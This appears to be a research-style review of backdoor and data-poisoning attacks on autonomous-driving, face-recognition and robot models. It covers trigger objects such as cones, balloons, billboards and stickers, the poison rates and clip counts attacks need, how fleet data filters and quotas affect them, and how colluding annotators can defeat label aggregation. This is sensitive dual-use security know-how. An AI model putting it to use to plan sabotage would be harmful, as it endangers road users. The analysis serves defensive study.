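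Researchers trained a classifier to distinguish two classes of object, using 3,000 computer-designed shapes from the ModelNet collection. They poisoned one class by deleting half of the points from some of its shapes at random, and kept the labels correct. In a second experiment, they trained a generator on the partly poisoned class, then trained the classifier on the generator's shapes.

They measured the damage as the increase in missed objects, divided by the number of test shapes:

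$$\frac{\text{misses after poisoning} - \text{misses before}}{\text{all test shapes}}.$$

At a poison rate of 40%, this was 5.8% without the generator and 17.6% with it. Only half of the 600 test shapes belonged to the poisoned class, so 17.6% means the classifier missed about an additional third of that class. At a rate of 10%, the figures were 1.2% and 6.4%.

The generator probably learned to produce damaged shapes and passed them on in larger numbers. A developer who generates extra scans from public data could spread poison in the same way. But a public contributor could hardly reach a poisoning rate of 40%. Single, complete shapes are also much simpler than street scans, so the percentages don't apply to a car's detector.

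### From KITTI to a fleet

KITTI has 7,481 labelled scans and nuScenes has about 40,000. Waymo trained STELLAR on 50 million examples from its own fleet. The table shows how many poisoned examples the rates in the LiDAR and fusion experiments would require in KITTI and in a dataset of 50 million examples.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Poison rate | Scans in KITTI | Same rate in 50 million |
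|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Scans and boxes | 2% | 65 | 1 million |
| Zhang and colleagues | Scans and boxes | 14% | 520 | 7 million |
| MOBA | Scans and boxes | 5% | 186 | 2.5 million |
| BadFusion | Images and boxes | 15% | 557 | 7.5 million |
| MIRAGE | Scans only | 0.5% | 16 | 250,000 |

As with the camera attacks, these studies don't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned scans or on their share of the training set. The difference matters because one person could record 16 scans of a strange object in an afternoon, but not 250,000. Parsons and Li already used nuScenes to train their substitute detector. Mixing the same 16 scans into a training set the size of nuScenes would be an easy first test, provided that a detector trained without them was also tested on the trigger.

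## Tests with physical objects as triggers

Roadside objects used to attack a vehicle fleet must first implant the backdoor by appearing in recordings that annotators label honestly and developers train on. Later, they must activate it in front of a moving vehicle. Most studies of "physical" attacks use real objects only to test activation. The researchers edit an object into the training files or falsify the labels, then show the trained model a real object. BadNets tested activation with a Post-it, Morph with photographs of traffic signs, and MOBA with a painted plate. MIRAGE aimed at implantation, but used digital points instead of a real object.

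A successful activation test means that a dishonest data supplier or annotator could trigger a backdoor without access to the vehicle's software. It is not evidence that an outsider who has only the trigger object, such as a traffic cone, could have planted the backdoor.

### Worn objects and false names

An early test of activation used face recognition. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven triggers: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They labeled the photographs showing one trigger with a false name, mixed them with ordinary photographs and fine-tuned the last two layers of three existing face-recognition networks on the combined set.

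When the falsely named photographs made up a quarter of the training set (about 140 images), six of the seven triggers made the networks return the attacker's chosen name at least 94% of the time, except for white tape on one network (81%). The seventh, earrings, worked 58–85% of the time, and the network with the highest figure recognised only 63% of ordinary faces correctly. Wenger and colleagues traced the failure to the earrings' position, because the networks rely on the centre of the face and make little use of its edges.

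The poisoned training photos in this study showed the real trigger object but were labeled with false names. The result therefore applies to a contributor who controls both the photos and the names, and who can supply 15–25% of a small dataset. The researchers also found that real objects activated backdoors they had implanted using photos with digital copies of the objects pasted in. Most later studies use pasted copies because editing photos takes much less work than staging them.

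### Traffic cones and lane lines

Lane-detection models trace the lines that a vehicle should stay between. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used two traffic cones as the trigger, one upright and one fallen, close together in the next lane. Cones are common on roads, but this arrangement is rare enough that ordinary traffic should not set off the backdoor. They pasted the cones into images from TuSimple, a public set with 3,626 training images, and redrew the lane line to lead into the neighbouring lane.

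They measured the effect as the angle $\alpha$ between two arrows in the camera image, both starting at the vehicle's position. The arrow $u$ runs to the point where the true lane ends in the image, and $v$ runs to the point where the predicted lane ends, so

$$\cos\alpha = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}.$$

Because the arrows lie in the image, an angle of 20° does not mean that the vehicle would turn by 20°.

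With 20 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training set, the cones shifted the predicted direction by an average of 16–25° on four models. Clean models shown the same cones were off by 1–3°. Raising the number of poisoned images to 100 added at most 5°. All the cones in these measurements were digital.

Han and colleagues also designed an attack that works even when annotators label images honestly. Developers usually shrink images before training, and an attacker who knows the shrinking method can alter pixels so that the small version shows something else. The annotator sees a right-hand bend and labels it correctly, but the model trains on an image of a left-hand bend with two cones, labeled as a right-hand bend. The resulting angles were 21–35°. This attack requires precise digital editing, so placing cones on a street would not achieve it.

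Han and colleagues ran the road tests with a Baidu Apollo car and a smaller unmanned ground vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road, with real cones at several distances from the camera. The ground vehicle detected a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, turned left and hit roadside trees. This is the clearest case of a real object activating a backdoor and making a real vehicle leave its path, but they present the road tests as examples and give no success rate for them. The success rate of about 96% in their introduction comes from the public dataset.

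Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, made the edited triggers look more natural. They calculated which part of the road most affects the model's output and had an image generator paint a cone or a patch of mud there. They poisoned 10% of the training images, about 360 in TuSimple and 8,800 in CULane, a larger set with busy city scenes. City scenes were harder to attack. On one model, their version of Han and colleagues' attack averaged 89% on TuSimple but 64% on CULane.

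They then placed cones of two types on four closed roads and took 100 photographs by day and night. They had trained the model to shift every lane line sideways by 60 pixels when the trigger appeared, and the success rate on the photographs was 57%. Simulated rain, blur and obstruction lowered it to 45–49%. With edited images and the mud trigger, the same attack on the same model had reached 74% on CULane and 92% on TuSimple.

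Liao and colleagues define success for this attack as the share of lane-line points that land within 20 pixels of where the attacker wants them. If they used the same definition for the photographs, the 57% is the share of points that moved as intended, and the attack may have worked in more or fewer than 57 photographs. The test did not use the model's output to drive a vehicle, so it does not show whether the error would last long enough to steer a car out of its lane.

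### A red balloon and a sudden acceleration

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model to decide what to do next. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained such models to recommend sudden braking or acceleration when an everyday object appears. For this attack, called BadVLMDriver, they used image-editing software to add a traffic cone, balloon, football, rose or fire hydrant to 3,000 front-camera images from nuScenes, and a language model to turn the correct advice into dangerous advice. They trained on each edited image together with its original, so that the object was the main difference between examples with dangerous advice and those with normal advice.

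Ni and colleagues tested the model on 100 real photographs of people holding a red balloon, at varying distances and in varying surroundings. They took some of the photographs themselves and found others online. The model recommended sudden acceleration 92% of the time, about as often as on edited images (89.5%), so the edited balloons were a close enough substitute for real ones. They tested the cone and the football on only 25 photographs each, too few for a precise estimate. The attack sometimes failed in cluttered scenes, such as one with many bicycles.

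The attacker in this study controls the model's training and supplies the finished model, while an outsider who contributes images does neither. The model's output was also a sentence of advice about a still photograph, and a planner that checks for pedestrians could reject that advice. In a test with the football, further training on 3,000 clean images brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

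Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, used faint, natural-looking reflections of cars, people or birds as triggers to make a driving model give needlessly long answers, which would delay its decisions. They used software to blend the reflections into both the training and the test images, so they did not test whether recording real reflections could implant the backdoor or whether a real reflection could activate it.

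### Billboards in a simulated town

*Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test of implantation. The attacker changes only the surroundings in which a car learns and does not edit any training files or labels.

The car has a model that classifies traffic lights as red, yellow or green. In the driving simulator CARLA, the researchers trained it in one town, where it scored 99.6%. It scored 65.5% in a second town, where the lights looked different, so the developer had a good reason to retrain it there. Retraining on clean recordings raised the score to 98.3%.

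The attacker puts electronic billboards beside some of the second town's 37 traffic lights, for example by buying advertising space. While the car collects data, the billboards show a dog when the light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. An honest annotator labels every light correctly. Because each colour always appears with the same animal in the recordings from those junctions, the model can fit the labels by learning the colours, the animals or both. Once the car is in use, the attacker swaps the pictures, so that green appears with the cat, red with the fish and yellow with the dog. A model that relied only on the billboards would read green as red, red as yellow and yellow as green.

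The table gives the retrained model's accuracy after the swap. The last column gives its accuracy across the whole town, including junctions that had no billboard during training.

| Lights with billboards in training | Share of lights | Accuracy at those lights | Accuracy at all lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 77% | 85% |
| 5 | 14% | 69% | 75% |
| 9 | 24% | 64% | 73% |
| 18 | 49% | 62% | 63% |
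| 37 | 100% | 34% | 34% |

Billboards at only three junctions caused errors elsewhere in the town. A model retrained on clean recordings scored 98.3% on test images that included billboards, so the errors came from the false association rather than from the presence of a distracting picture.

Even with billboards at every light, the model was right about a third of the time. If it had relied only on the animals, it would have been wrong every time, so it presumably still used the colours to some extent. Patel and colleagues counted any wrong answer as damage, so the table doesn't show how often the model gave the wrong answer that the billboard suggested.

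Moving the billboards by a few metres between training and use made little difference to the attack, and other pictures worked about as well as the animals. When the developer retrained only the last layers, the attack was weaker, and with 18 lights poisoned, accuracy at those lights was 74% instead of 62%.

A few placed objects can also produce a great deal of poison. The second town's recordings contained 12,400 images of each light colour, or 37,200 in total. If the car recorded equally often at every light, three billboards would appear in about

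$$\frac{3}{37} \times 37{,}200 \approx 3{,}000$$

images. Many of them would be nearly identical, so they would probably teach the model less than 3,000 separate scenes would.

The main weakness of the evidence is that it comes from a simulator, whose cameras, weather and billboards are simpler than real ones. The developer also retrained on recordings from a single town, so the attacker's billboards appeared in a larger share of the data than a few billboards would in recordings from a national fleet. And a system that crops each image to the traffic light before classifying it would cut out the billboard.

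### Honest photographs of people in sunglasses

The title of Dao, Le and colleagues' *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (2024) suggests another test of implantation, since every label is correct and the trigger is a real object. But the main attack needs digital editing in place of the object. Suppose an employee wants a face-recognition system to mistake him for the chief executive when he wears sunglasses. The attacker makes faint changes to photographs of the executive, who is not wearing the sunglasses in any of them. The changes are chosen to minimise

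$$1 - \frac{\nabla L_{\text{poison}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{attack}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{poison}}\| \, \|\nabla L_{\text{attack}}\|}.$$

Here $\nabla L_{\text{poison}}$ gives the direction in which training on the altered photographs moves the model's parameters. $\nabla L_{\text{attack}}$ gives the direction in which training on photographs of the employee in sunglasses, labelled with the executive's name, would move them. When the two directions match, the expression is zero, and the harmless-looking photographs have much the same effect as falsely labelled ones.

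The researchers photographed ten volunteers. In the main test, they altered 10% of the target person's pictures, changing each pixel by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels, and the attack succeeded 98–100% of the time for all five pairs of people. When they halved the permitted change, the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. With a tennis ball as the trigger, an animal classifier misclassified cats as the chosen species in only 10–36% of cases, probably because a ball beside a cat doesn't hide any of the features that identify the cat.

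Dao, Doan and Wong's *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2026), the version presented at the AAAI conference, also relies on digitally altering photographs that do not contain the trigger. Both papers therefore test whether a physical object can activate a backdoor that was implanted digitally.

The 2024 paper includes a small baseline test of implantation with a real camera. The researchers added unedited, correctly labelled photographs of the target person wearing sunglasses to the training data. For four of the five pairs, the attack never worked on the main network. For the fifth, it succeeded 35% of the time when these photographs equalled 5% of the target person's pictures, and 82% of the time at 10%.

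The target person in the successful pair wore black glasses in most of the ordinary photographs. Without added pictures, the model mistook the other person in sunglasses for the target 26% of the time. Adding 12 genuine pictures raised this to 75% in a separate run, so they strengthened an existing confusion. On another network, success ranged from 0% to 99% depending on the pair. An attacker who can only pose for photographs may succeed, but would have trouble predicting when.

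Everyday objects used as triggers can also activate a backdoor by accident. When Dao and colleagues used a fake beard as the trigger for their edited-photo attack, other objects resembling it activated the backdoor about half the time. With sunglasses as the trigger, this happened less than 1% of the time.

### Robots that learn from demonstrations

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It learns from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task, often under a person's control. The recorded movement serves as the label, so whoever contributes a demonstration controls both the scene and the label. A contributor could put a blue cup on the table, write an instruction to move a bowl, and guide the robot's arm to the cup instead. The recording would need no editing because the object and the movement would be real, and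 only the mismatch between the movement and the instruction would reveal the attack.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack of this type on a real robot arm. For each of four tasks, the training data had 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones. The attack was meant to make the arm ignore its instruction and put a blue cup on a white plate whenever the cup was on the table. The arm did so in 46 of 80 trials. It failed the instructed task in 72 of 80 trials, but this figure overstates the backdoor's effect, because the same model also failed in 32 of 80 trials without the cup.

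However, the attacker in this study runs the training. The attacker uses a procedure that keeps the many clean demonstrations from outweighing the few poisoned ones, and a program that adjusts the trigger's surface, size and position to suit the model. In one simulated test, the full attack worked 86% of the time, compared with 69% with a simpler training procedure and 20% with an unadjusted trigger. Across all the simulated tests, the new attack averaged 78.2%, while the stronger of two older attacks averaged 15.5% at the same 1% poison rate. In simulation, software rendered the trigger into the recorded scenes. The paper's main text does not specify whether the researchers filmed the poisoned demonstrations for the real arm with a cup on the table or edited the cup in.

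Other robot studies mostly add their triggers in software. *FlowHijack* (2026) renders everyday objects, such as a potted plant, into the scene. *AttackVLA* (2025) inserts an object into the images, adds a phrase to the instruction and replaces the recorded movements. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), the trigger combines an unusual starting pose with a faint pattern added to every camera frame, which no physical object could reproduce. *BadVLA* (2025) used blocks, mugs and sticks as triggers in simulation. Its own training method reached success rates of up to 98% with mugs and sticks, but the plain data poisoning it tested for comparison failed.

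GoBA, an attack that uses common objects as triggers, comes closer to what a contributor could do. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), it works through the training data and needs no access to the model's parameters when the robot is in use. In a simulated example in *TMT* (2026), the robot is told to put groceries in a basket but instead carries off the trigger, a box. GoBA, one of the two older attacks that Huang and colleagues retested, averaged 8–17% on their four models.

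A contributor may need to poison very few demonstrations. *SilentDrift* (2026) assumed an attacker with access only to the data and poisoned one demonstration per task, or 2%, in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) added three poisoned demonstrations to 320 clean ones of a real arm moving a Lego brick. The arm then failed every time its instruction contained the trigger word, and otherwise succeeded about half the time. With one poisoned demonstration, the success rate with the trigger word was 6.7%, but the unfamiliar word alone lowered a clean model's success rate to 27.8%. Bühler and Schutera made the poisoned demonstrations by editing existing recordings, repeating the first camera image and replacing every movement with a fixed position. Their experiment doesn't test either claim about objects, because the trigger was a word.

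Bühler and Schutera also estimated what an attack on shared data would take. The LeRobot community collection held 22,900 demonstrations in 481 datasets, so poisoning the same 1% share would require about 230 demonstrations. Far fewer might be enough if success depends more on the number of poisoned demonstrations than on their share, but they did not test this. Neither they nor Huang and colleagues poisoned Open X-Embodiment, a much larger shared collection from many kinds of robot, where one contributor's demonstrations would be diluted by far more varied data.

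### From the street to the road test

The table sorts the main studies by how the trigger got into the training data and where the researchers tested the result. The two rows for Dao and colleagues refer to the 2024 paper.

| Study | Trigger in the training data | Labels | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues | Photographed on people | False | Real photographs |
| Han and colleagues | Edited in | False, or correct until resizing | Real vehicles |
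| Liao and colleagues | Edited in | False | Real photographs |
| Ni and colleagues | Edited in | False | Real photographs |
| Patel and colleagues | Placed in a simulated town | Correct | Simulated town |
| Dao and colleagues, main attack | Absent, pixels altered | Correct | Real photographs |
| Dao and colleagues, baseline | Photographed on people | Correct | Real photographs |
| Huang and colleagues | Rendered in simulation, unspecified for the real arm | False movements | Simulation and real arm |

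None of these studies tests the whole attack, in which someone places an object, a fleet records it, a model is retrained on those recordings, and a vehicle then fails on the road. Patel and colleagues complete the sequence only in a simulator. The sunglasses baseline uses real objects and correct labels, but its images are close-up faces, where the trigger covers much of what the model relies on. Han and colleagues made a real ground vehicle leave its path, but they had trained its model on edited images.

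Researchers could close most of this gap on a test track. They could put stickers on some speed-limit signs, record the signs from a moving car and have annotators who know nothing of the attack label the images. They would then train one model with these recordings and another with recordings of the same signs without stickers, and run both in a car as it passes a stop sign with a sticker. If only the first model misread the stop sign, the stickers on the speed-limit signs would have implanted the backdoor. Mixing the same recordings into larger and larger driving datasets would show how quickly ordinary data dilute the effect. The experiment would not test whether a fleet would keep such recordings, and most fleets keep only part of what their cameras see.

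## How vehicle and robot fleets select the data they train on

A large fleet records far more than its developer can store. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), who leads Tesla's AI team, says the company's cars could produce about 500 years of driving, or 4.4 million hours, every day. He calls most of it boring and says Tesla decides what is interesting before collecting it. An attacker who alters a road sign therefore needs footage of the sign to pass filters that discard nearly everything the cars record.

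### Who supplies the recordings

Some developers record with their own cars. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes 3.6 million 20-second clips that NVIDIA recorded with its own driving platform. Tesla also runs test cars, which its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* describes as a source of camera and sensor data for training. A small test fleet rarely passes any given sign, so it is unlikely to record an altered one.

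Customer cars pass many more signs. Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* says owners must consent before their cars share recordings for training, and that the recordings stay anonymous unless they come from a collision or an airbag deployment. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* adds that cars collect them "only in limited scenarios".

comma.ai's system is more open. Its devices upload driving data by default, and the company trains on it, according to the *openpilot Documentation*. (openpilot is the company's driver-assistance software.) In 2025, its training list held 2.24 million one-minute segments from 15,201 devices, an average of 148 per device.

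The newest Tesla and comma.ai systems turn camera images directly into steering and acceleration, and they learn partly from what drivers did in the recordings. As with robot demonstrations, a customer can therefore influence both the scene and the label, which is the recorded driving, whereas a stranger who places a sticker controls only the scene.

Tesla relies on its own data collectors for its humanoid robot Optimus. According to a 2025 Tesla recruitment notice, in-house staff label recordings from both these collectors and the vehicle fleet. Outsiders therefore have much less access to this data than to a shared collection such as LeRobot's. But Elluswamy says Tesla trains its driving and simulation networks on common data from all its robots, so a poisoned street recording could in principle influence a network that also controls Optimus.

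### What makes a car upload a clip

Karpathy's *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, a Tesla patent granted in May 2025, describes one method. Engineers start with something the driving model handles badly, such as a tyre in the road or a tunnel exit. They train a small classifier on perhaps a hundred or a thousand examples and send it to cars wirelessly. (The patent calls it a "trigger classifier", but it is unrelated to a backdoor trigger.) The classifier scores each image using the internal output of the driving network already running in the car.

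The car uploads the recording if the score is high enough and any other conditions hold. These can include the car's location or whether an automated driving feature has just disengaged. In one version, a car collects at most one recording every 30 minutes. Staff then review and annotate the uploads, and the company trains a new model.

A patent shows what a company has designed, which may differ from what it does today. But Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, also mentioned small networks that detect specific scenarios, explicit rules, and comparisons of the model's predictions with what happened. *Are All Data Necessary?* (2025) describes one such comparison, Tesla's "shadow mode", which marks a recording for storage when the model's planned path differs from what the driver did.

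A classifier that looks for tyres will normally not flag a sticker on a speed-limit sign, and neither will shadow mode if the current model still reads the sign correctly. Images of an object that confuses the current model are more likely to be uploaded, but staff are then more likely to study them. The 30-minute limit would hold a single car circling the sign to 48 recordings a day, but it would not affect a thousand different cars that each pass once.

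Shadow mode could also expose a backdoor later. If a poisoned model's planned path ran through a stop sign that had a sticker on it while human drivers stopped, cars would upload the disagreements together with examples of correct driving. The developer could then train on these samples, which would weaken the backdoor.

Other designs are more likely to select unusual objects. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) proposes that cars keep recordings that are new, uncertain or safety-critical. The novelty criterion makes a car more likely to keep a recording of an object that no car has seen before.

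### The search for rare scenes

Waymo has published the clearest figures on how much driving is kept after such a search. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built a public dataset of unusual situations. In a test on 6,391,012 miles of driving logs, automated rules and a language model selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of that, leaving about 0.03% of the original miles. The criteria included animals and damaging debris on the road, and the team also used Google's Gemini to search for specific rare objects.

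According to *Are All Data Necessary?*, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto similarly searches its driving databases for rare or difficult scenes and then filters them by hand.

A search like this reduces the number of poisoned clips but can raise their share of what remains. Let $\pi$ be the poison rate in the raw recordings, $s_p$ the share of poisoned clips that the search keeps, and $s_c$ the share of clean clips that it keeps. The new poison rate is

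$$\pi' = \frac{\pi s_p}{\pi s_p + (1-\pi)s_c} \approx \pi\,\frac{s_p}{s_c},$$

where the approximation holds if poison is rare both before and after the search. If a fleet keeps 0.03% of ordinary clips but 1% of clips with a strange object, the poison rate rises about 33-fold even though the attacker loses 99% of the poisoned clips. Such a search therefore helps an attacker whose success depends on the poison rate, and hurts one who needs a fixed count.

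The object has to be unusual in a way the search can detect. *DriveWAM* (2026) used a vision-language model to tag 306,152 driving clips for features such as road debris, animals, construction and accidents. A sofa in the road would match one of these tags, but a small sticker on a sign probably would not. The sticker could still get in by chance, because *DriveWAM* also included a random half of the remaining lower-scoring clips to represent ordinary driving.

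Quotas can also help an attacker. NVIDIA chose the *Cosmos* clips to match a target mix, then searched again to guarantee a minimum number with rare structures such as tollbooths and tunnels. The target mix limits how much one common kind of scene can contribute. But the minimum helps an attacker who alters a tollbooth, because the developer has few tollbooth clips and may keep most of those it finds.

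### Duplicates, labels and the final mix

Removing near-duplicates probably hinders a roadside attacker more than any other filter. A hundred cars passing the same sign produce a hundred similar clips, and a developer who wants variety needs only a few of them. *AXE* (2026), a report on a driving competition, describes four rounds of selection from about 10,000 labelled clips, with 1,400 unique clips left after duplicates across the rounds were removed. This step removes repeat selections of the same clip, but it may leave different recordings of the same corner.

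The method in *Are All Data Necessary?* prunes driving data to keep the vehicles' paths as varied as possible. An altered speed-limit sign normally doesn't change the path of the cars that pass it, so a filter based only on paths would treat most of their clips as redundant.

The remaining clips need labels. CleanTechnica's *How Tesla's Autopilot Team Refines an Unfathomable Amount of Data* (2021) reported that Tesla began building an automatic labelling system because its human labellers could not keep up. GreyB's *Generating Ground Truth For Machine Learning From Time Series Elements* summarises a Tesla patent on deriving the label for one moment from a group of recordings over time. Another method compares new recordings with an existing 3D model of the place, according to Not Tesla App's *How Tesla Will Automate Data Labeling for FSD*.

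These methods make it harder to cause a false label with a sticker. If the 3D model already contains a stop sign, the software can label it correctly even when the sticker makes it misread the sign in a single image. But accurate labelling does not prevent a clean-label attack, which relies on correctly labelled examples.

The worst case for the developer is an object that fools the labelling software from every angle. Every clip of it would receive the same false label, which would have the same effect as a dishonest annotator mislabelling them all. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes automatic quality checks on such labels, but a check that uses a model similar to the labelling software's could make the same mistake.

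Human reviewers would notice a large, strange object more easily than a small sticker, but they may not be looking for sabotage. Waymo's reviewers removed scenes that were not unusual enough, so a scene with a real object in the road could pass because it shows a genuinely rare event.

The last step is to mix the selected recordings with other data. *HelloWorld* (2026) trains a model to generate driving video. A check on caption quality cut its fleet samples from 1.51 million to 1.28 million, and these make up 35.1% of the training samples in the first stage. The rest are general-purpose video, which dilutes the street recordings but may give outsiders another way to insert poisoned data.

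comma.ai puts less weight on carefully chosen rare cases. For *openpilot 0.11*, released in 2026, it trained a simulator on 2.5 million minutes of unlabelled fleet video, and then trained a smaller driving model inside that simulator. To implant a backdoor this way, an attacker would have to make the simulator reproduce both the trigger and the wrong response to it.

### Three clips from 30,000 passes

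A simple calculation shows how these filters combine. Suppose fleet cars pass one altered sign 1,000 times a day for 30 days, upload one pass in 1,000, and the developer keeps one upload in 10. These numbers are invented for illustration. The expected number of clips in the training set is

$$1{,}000 \times 30 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} = 3.$$

Overall, 0.01% of passes survive. At the 0.03% rate of Waymo's search, nine of the attacker's clips would survive. But Waymo's rate is only a rough guide, because it was measured over miles of ordinary driving and Waymo was building a dataset of rare scenes.

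| Assumption | Expected clips |
|---|---|
| One sign, as above | 3 |
| One sign, one pass in 100 uploaded | 30 |
| Ten signs in different places | 30 |
| One sign, near-duplicates reduced to one clip | 1 |
| Ten signs, near-duplicates reduced to one clip per sign | 10 |

The actual number of uploads could also be far from the average of three. All the cars follow the same upload rules, so they will tend to upload footage of a given sign either many times or not at all. A sign with a sticker might produce thousands of uploads if Tesla asked its fleet for damaged speed-limit signs during that month, but none in most other months.

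A training clip in Waymo's dataset lasts 20 seconds and has ten images a second from each of eight cameras, or 1,600 images, so three clips contain 4,800. Most won't show the sign. If 30 in each clip do, the 90 images share the same sign, background and weather, and the model would learn much less from them than from 90 separate scenes.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. With $n$ clips, $m$ images in each and a correlation of $\rho$ between images from the same clip, the number of equivalent independent samples is

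$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{90}{1 + 29 \times 0.9} \approx 3.3,$$

if $\rho$ is 0.9. The formula measures how well samples estimate an average, so it is only an analogy for training a network. Images from different distances do teach the model something extra. On the other hand, the formula treats the three clips as independent, although they all show the same sign.

Stickers on ten signs in different places are therefore more useful to an attacker than ten times as many clips of one sign. Clips of different signs are more likely to survive the removal of near-duplicates, and they train the model to recognise the trigger against different backgrounds. But road crews and residents are also more likely to notice and remove a sticker when there are ten of them.

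A contributor's account could help an attacker more than altering extra signs would. The average device on comma.ai's list supplied 148 segments, about 50 times the three clips in the estimate. Someone who controlled one such device could drive past altered signs repeatedly and choose how the car responded. But all 148 segments would make up only 0.007% of the list, and many would probably show the same roads.

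A developer can limit this risk by capping how much data it accepts from each device. That may be harder for Tesla, which promises that its training clips are not linked to an owner. But the system in the patent records the location, so a developer could still notice many clips from one junction.

### How three clips compare with published counts

Three clips are fewer than most successful attacks on perception models have used. Several experiments with cameras and LiDAR reported effects with roughly 12 to 30 poisoned samples, but most of them used small training sets, false labels or digitally edited triggers, advantages the street attacker lacks. Ten signs would raise the number of clips to that range, but the clips still wouldn't be equivalent to the samples in those experiments.

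Poisoning attacks on language models have worked with 250 documents. If an attack on a driving model needed 250 separate clips, and each sign produced three, the attacker would need about 84 signs. Nobody has shown that the figure of 250 applies to driving models.

Which dataset the clips enter may matter as much as how many there are. Three clips would be a tiny part of the 50 million examples behind Waymo's STELLAR, but 0.15% of the 2,037 training clips in WOD-E2E. Fine-tuning on a small collection of rare scenes could therefore give an odd object much more influence than its share of the fleet's driving would suggest.

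### Whether secret rules protect a fleet

Outsiders generally don't know which objects a company is currently searching for, how it removes near-duplicates or when it will retrain. Some companies reveal little more than how much data they use. XPeng, another Chinese carmaker, said it used hundreds of millions of frames of real driving, according to AutoTechInsight's *Xpeng unveils X-Mind predictive world model for autonomous driving*. An attacker who leaves a sticker on a sign can't easily tell whether any clip of it entered training, and so can't adjust the attack.

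This uncertainty makes an attack less reliable, but a developer shouldn't depend on it for protection. Patents and talks have revealed much of Tesla's general method, and the classifiers in the patent run on customers' cars. Soon after Tesla began collecting video clips from customers, one owner captured the data a Model S was uploading, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot data*. A former employee or a supplier could know more.

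Information about a model's weaknesses may be especially useful to an attacker. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) warns that test results can guide later attacks because they show which unusual cases a model handles badly. Developers also use these results to decide what data to collect, so someone who knew that a model struggled with tollbooths could guess that its developer would soon want more recordings of them. A cap on clips from one place or device would still limit that person's influence, even if the cap were public.

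## Studies of annotators who mislabel on purpose

Annotators choose the labels but usually can't change the images, while a stranger who puts a sticker on a road sign can't control how anyone labels the recording.

### Who labels, and who checks

Developers buy labels from online marketplaces, hire contractors with their own labelling teams, rely on volunteers, or use their own staff. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, give the example of ImageNet, more than 14 million images that people labelled by hand on Amazon's marketplace Mechanical Turk. Anyone can join the pool of anonymous workers and earn a small fee per task. A marketplace worker normally sees a small part of a dataset, while a contractor may see all of it.

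Developers have several ways to catch bad work. They ask several people the same question and take the majority answer, slip in test questions whose answers they already know, or have a reviewer re-examine a sample. They can also give more weight to reliable workers, using a method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It describes each worker $m$ by a table of error rates,

$$A_m(k', k) = \Pr(\text{worker } m \text{ answers } k' \mid \text{the true label is } k),$$

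and combines the answers $a_m$ to one item as

$$\Pr(\text{true label is } k \mid \text{answers}) \propto \pi_k \prod_m A_m(a_m, k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose true label is $k$. At the start nobody knows the true labels or the error rates. The method makes a first guess at the labels, for instance by majority vote, estimates each worker's error rates from that guess, uses them to improve the labels, and repeats until the results settle.

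This works well against lazy workers. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) defines a spammer as someone whose answers don't depend on the true label. A spammer's answer therefore contributes the same factor to every label $k$ and has no influence. Even a worker who is reliably wrong can be useful. The method in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) separates suspected adversaries from honest workers, condenses the adversaries' answers into one estimated label per item, and combines that label with the honest answers.

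### Workers who are honest almost all the time

Suppose one stop sign in 100 has a yellow sticker, and a dishonest worker labels those signs "speed limit" and everything else correctly. The worker is then 99% accurate on stop signs, the same as a slightly careless person would be. If the developer tests the worker on 20 randomly chosen stop signs, the chance that at least one has a sticker is $1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$, and one wrong answer in 20 looks like an honest mistake.

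Weighting can make matters worse when such workers collude. Suppose two of them and one honest worker label the same stickered stop sign. All three have a record of 99% accuracy and a 1% rate of confusing the two signs. If both signs are equally common, the formula gives

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{speed limit})}{\Pr(\text{stop})} = \frac{0.99 \times 0.99 \times 0.01}{0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} = 99,$$

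so the software is 99% sure of the false label. The formula multiplies the error rates because it assumes that workers err independently, and that their errors depend only on the true class. Colluders who react to a sticker violate both assumptions.

Simulations have had more reassuring results, but they modelled a different threat. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) added up to 40 saboteurs to a pool of 40 ordinary workers and 5 experts. Two probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until saboteurs made up about 35% of the pool, although results varied more from run to run as saboteurs were added. A weighted vote did much worse, and was less accurate than a plain majority vote once saboteurs reached about 30% of the pool. In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023), colluders all gave the same randomly chosen label, and a weighted vote withstood them better than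 a plain vote did.

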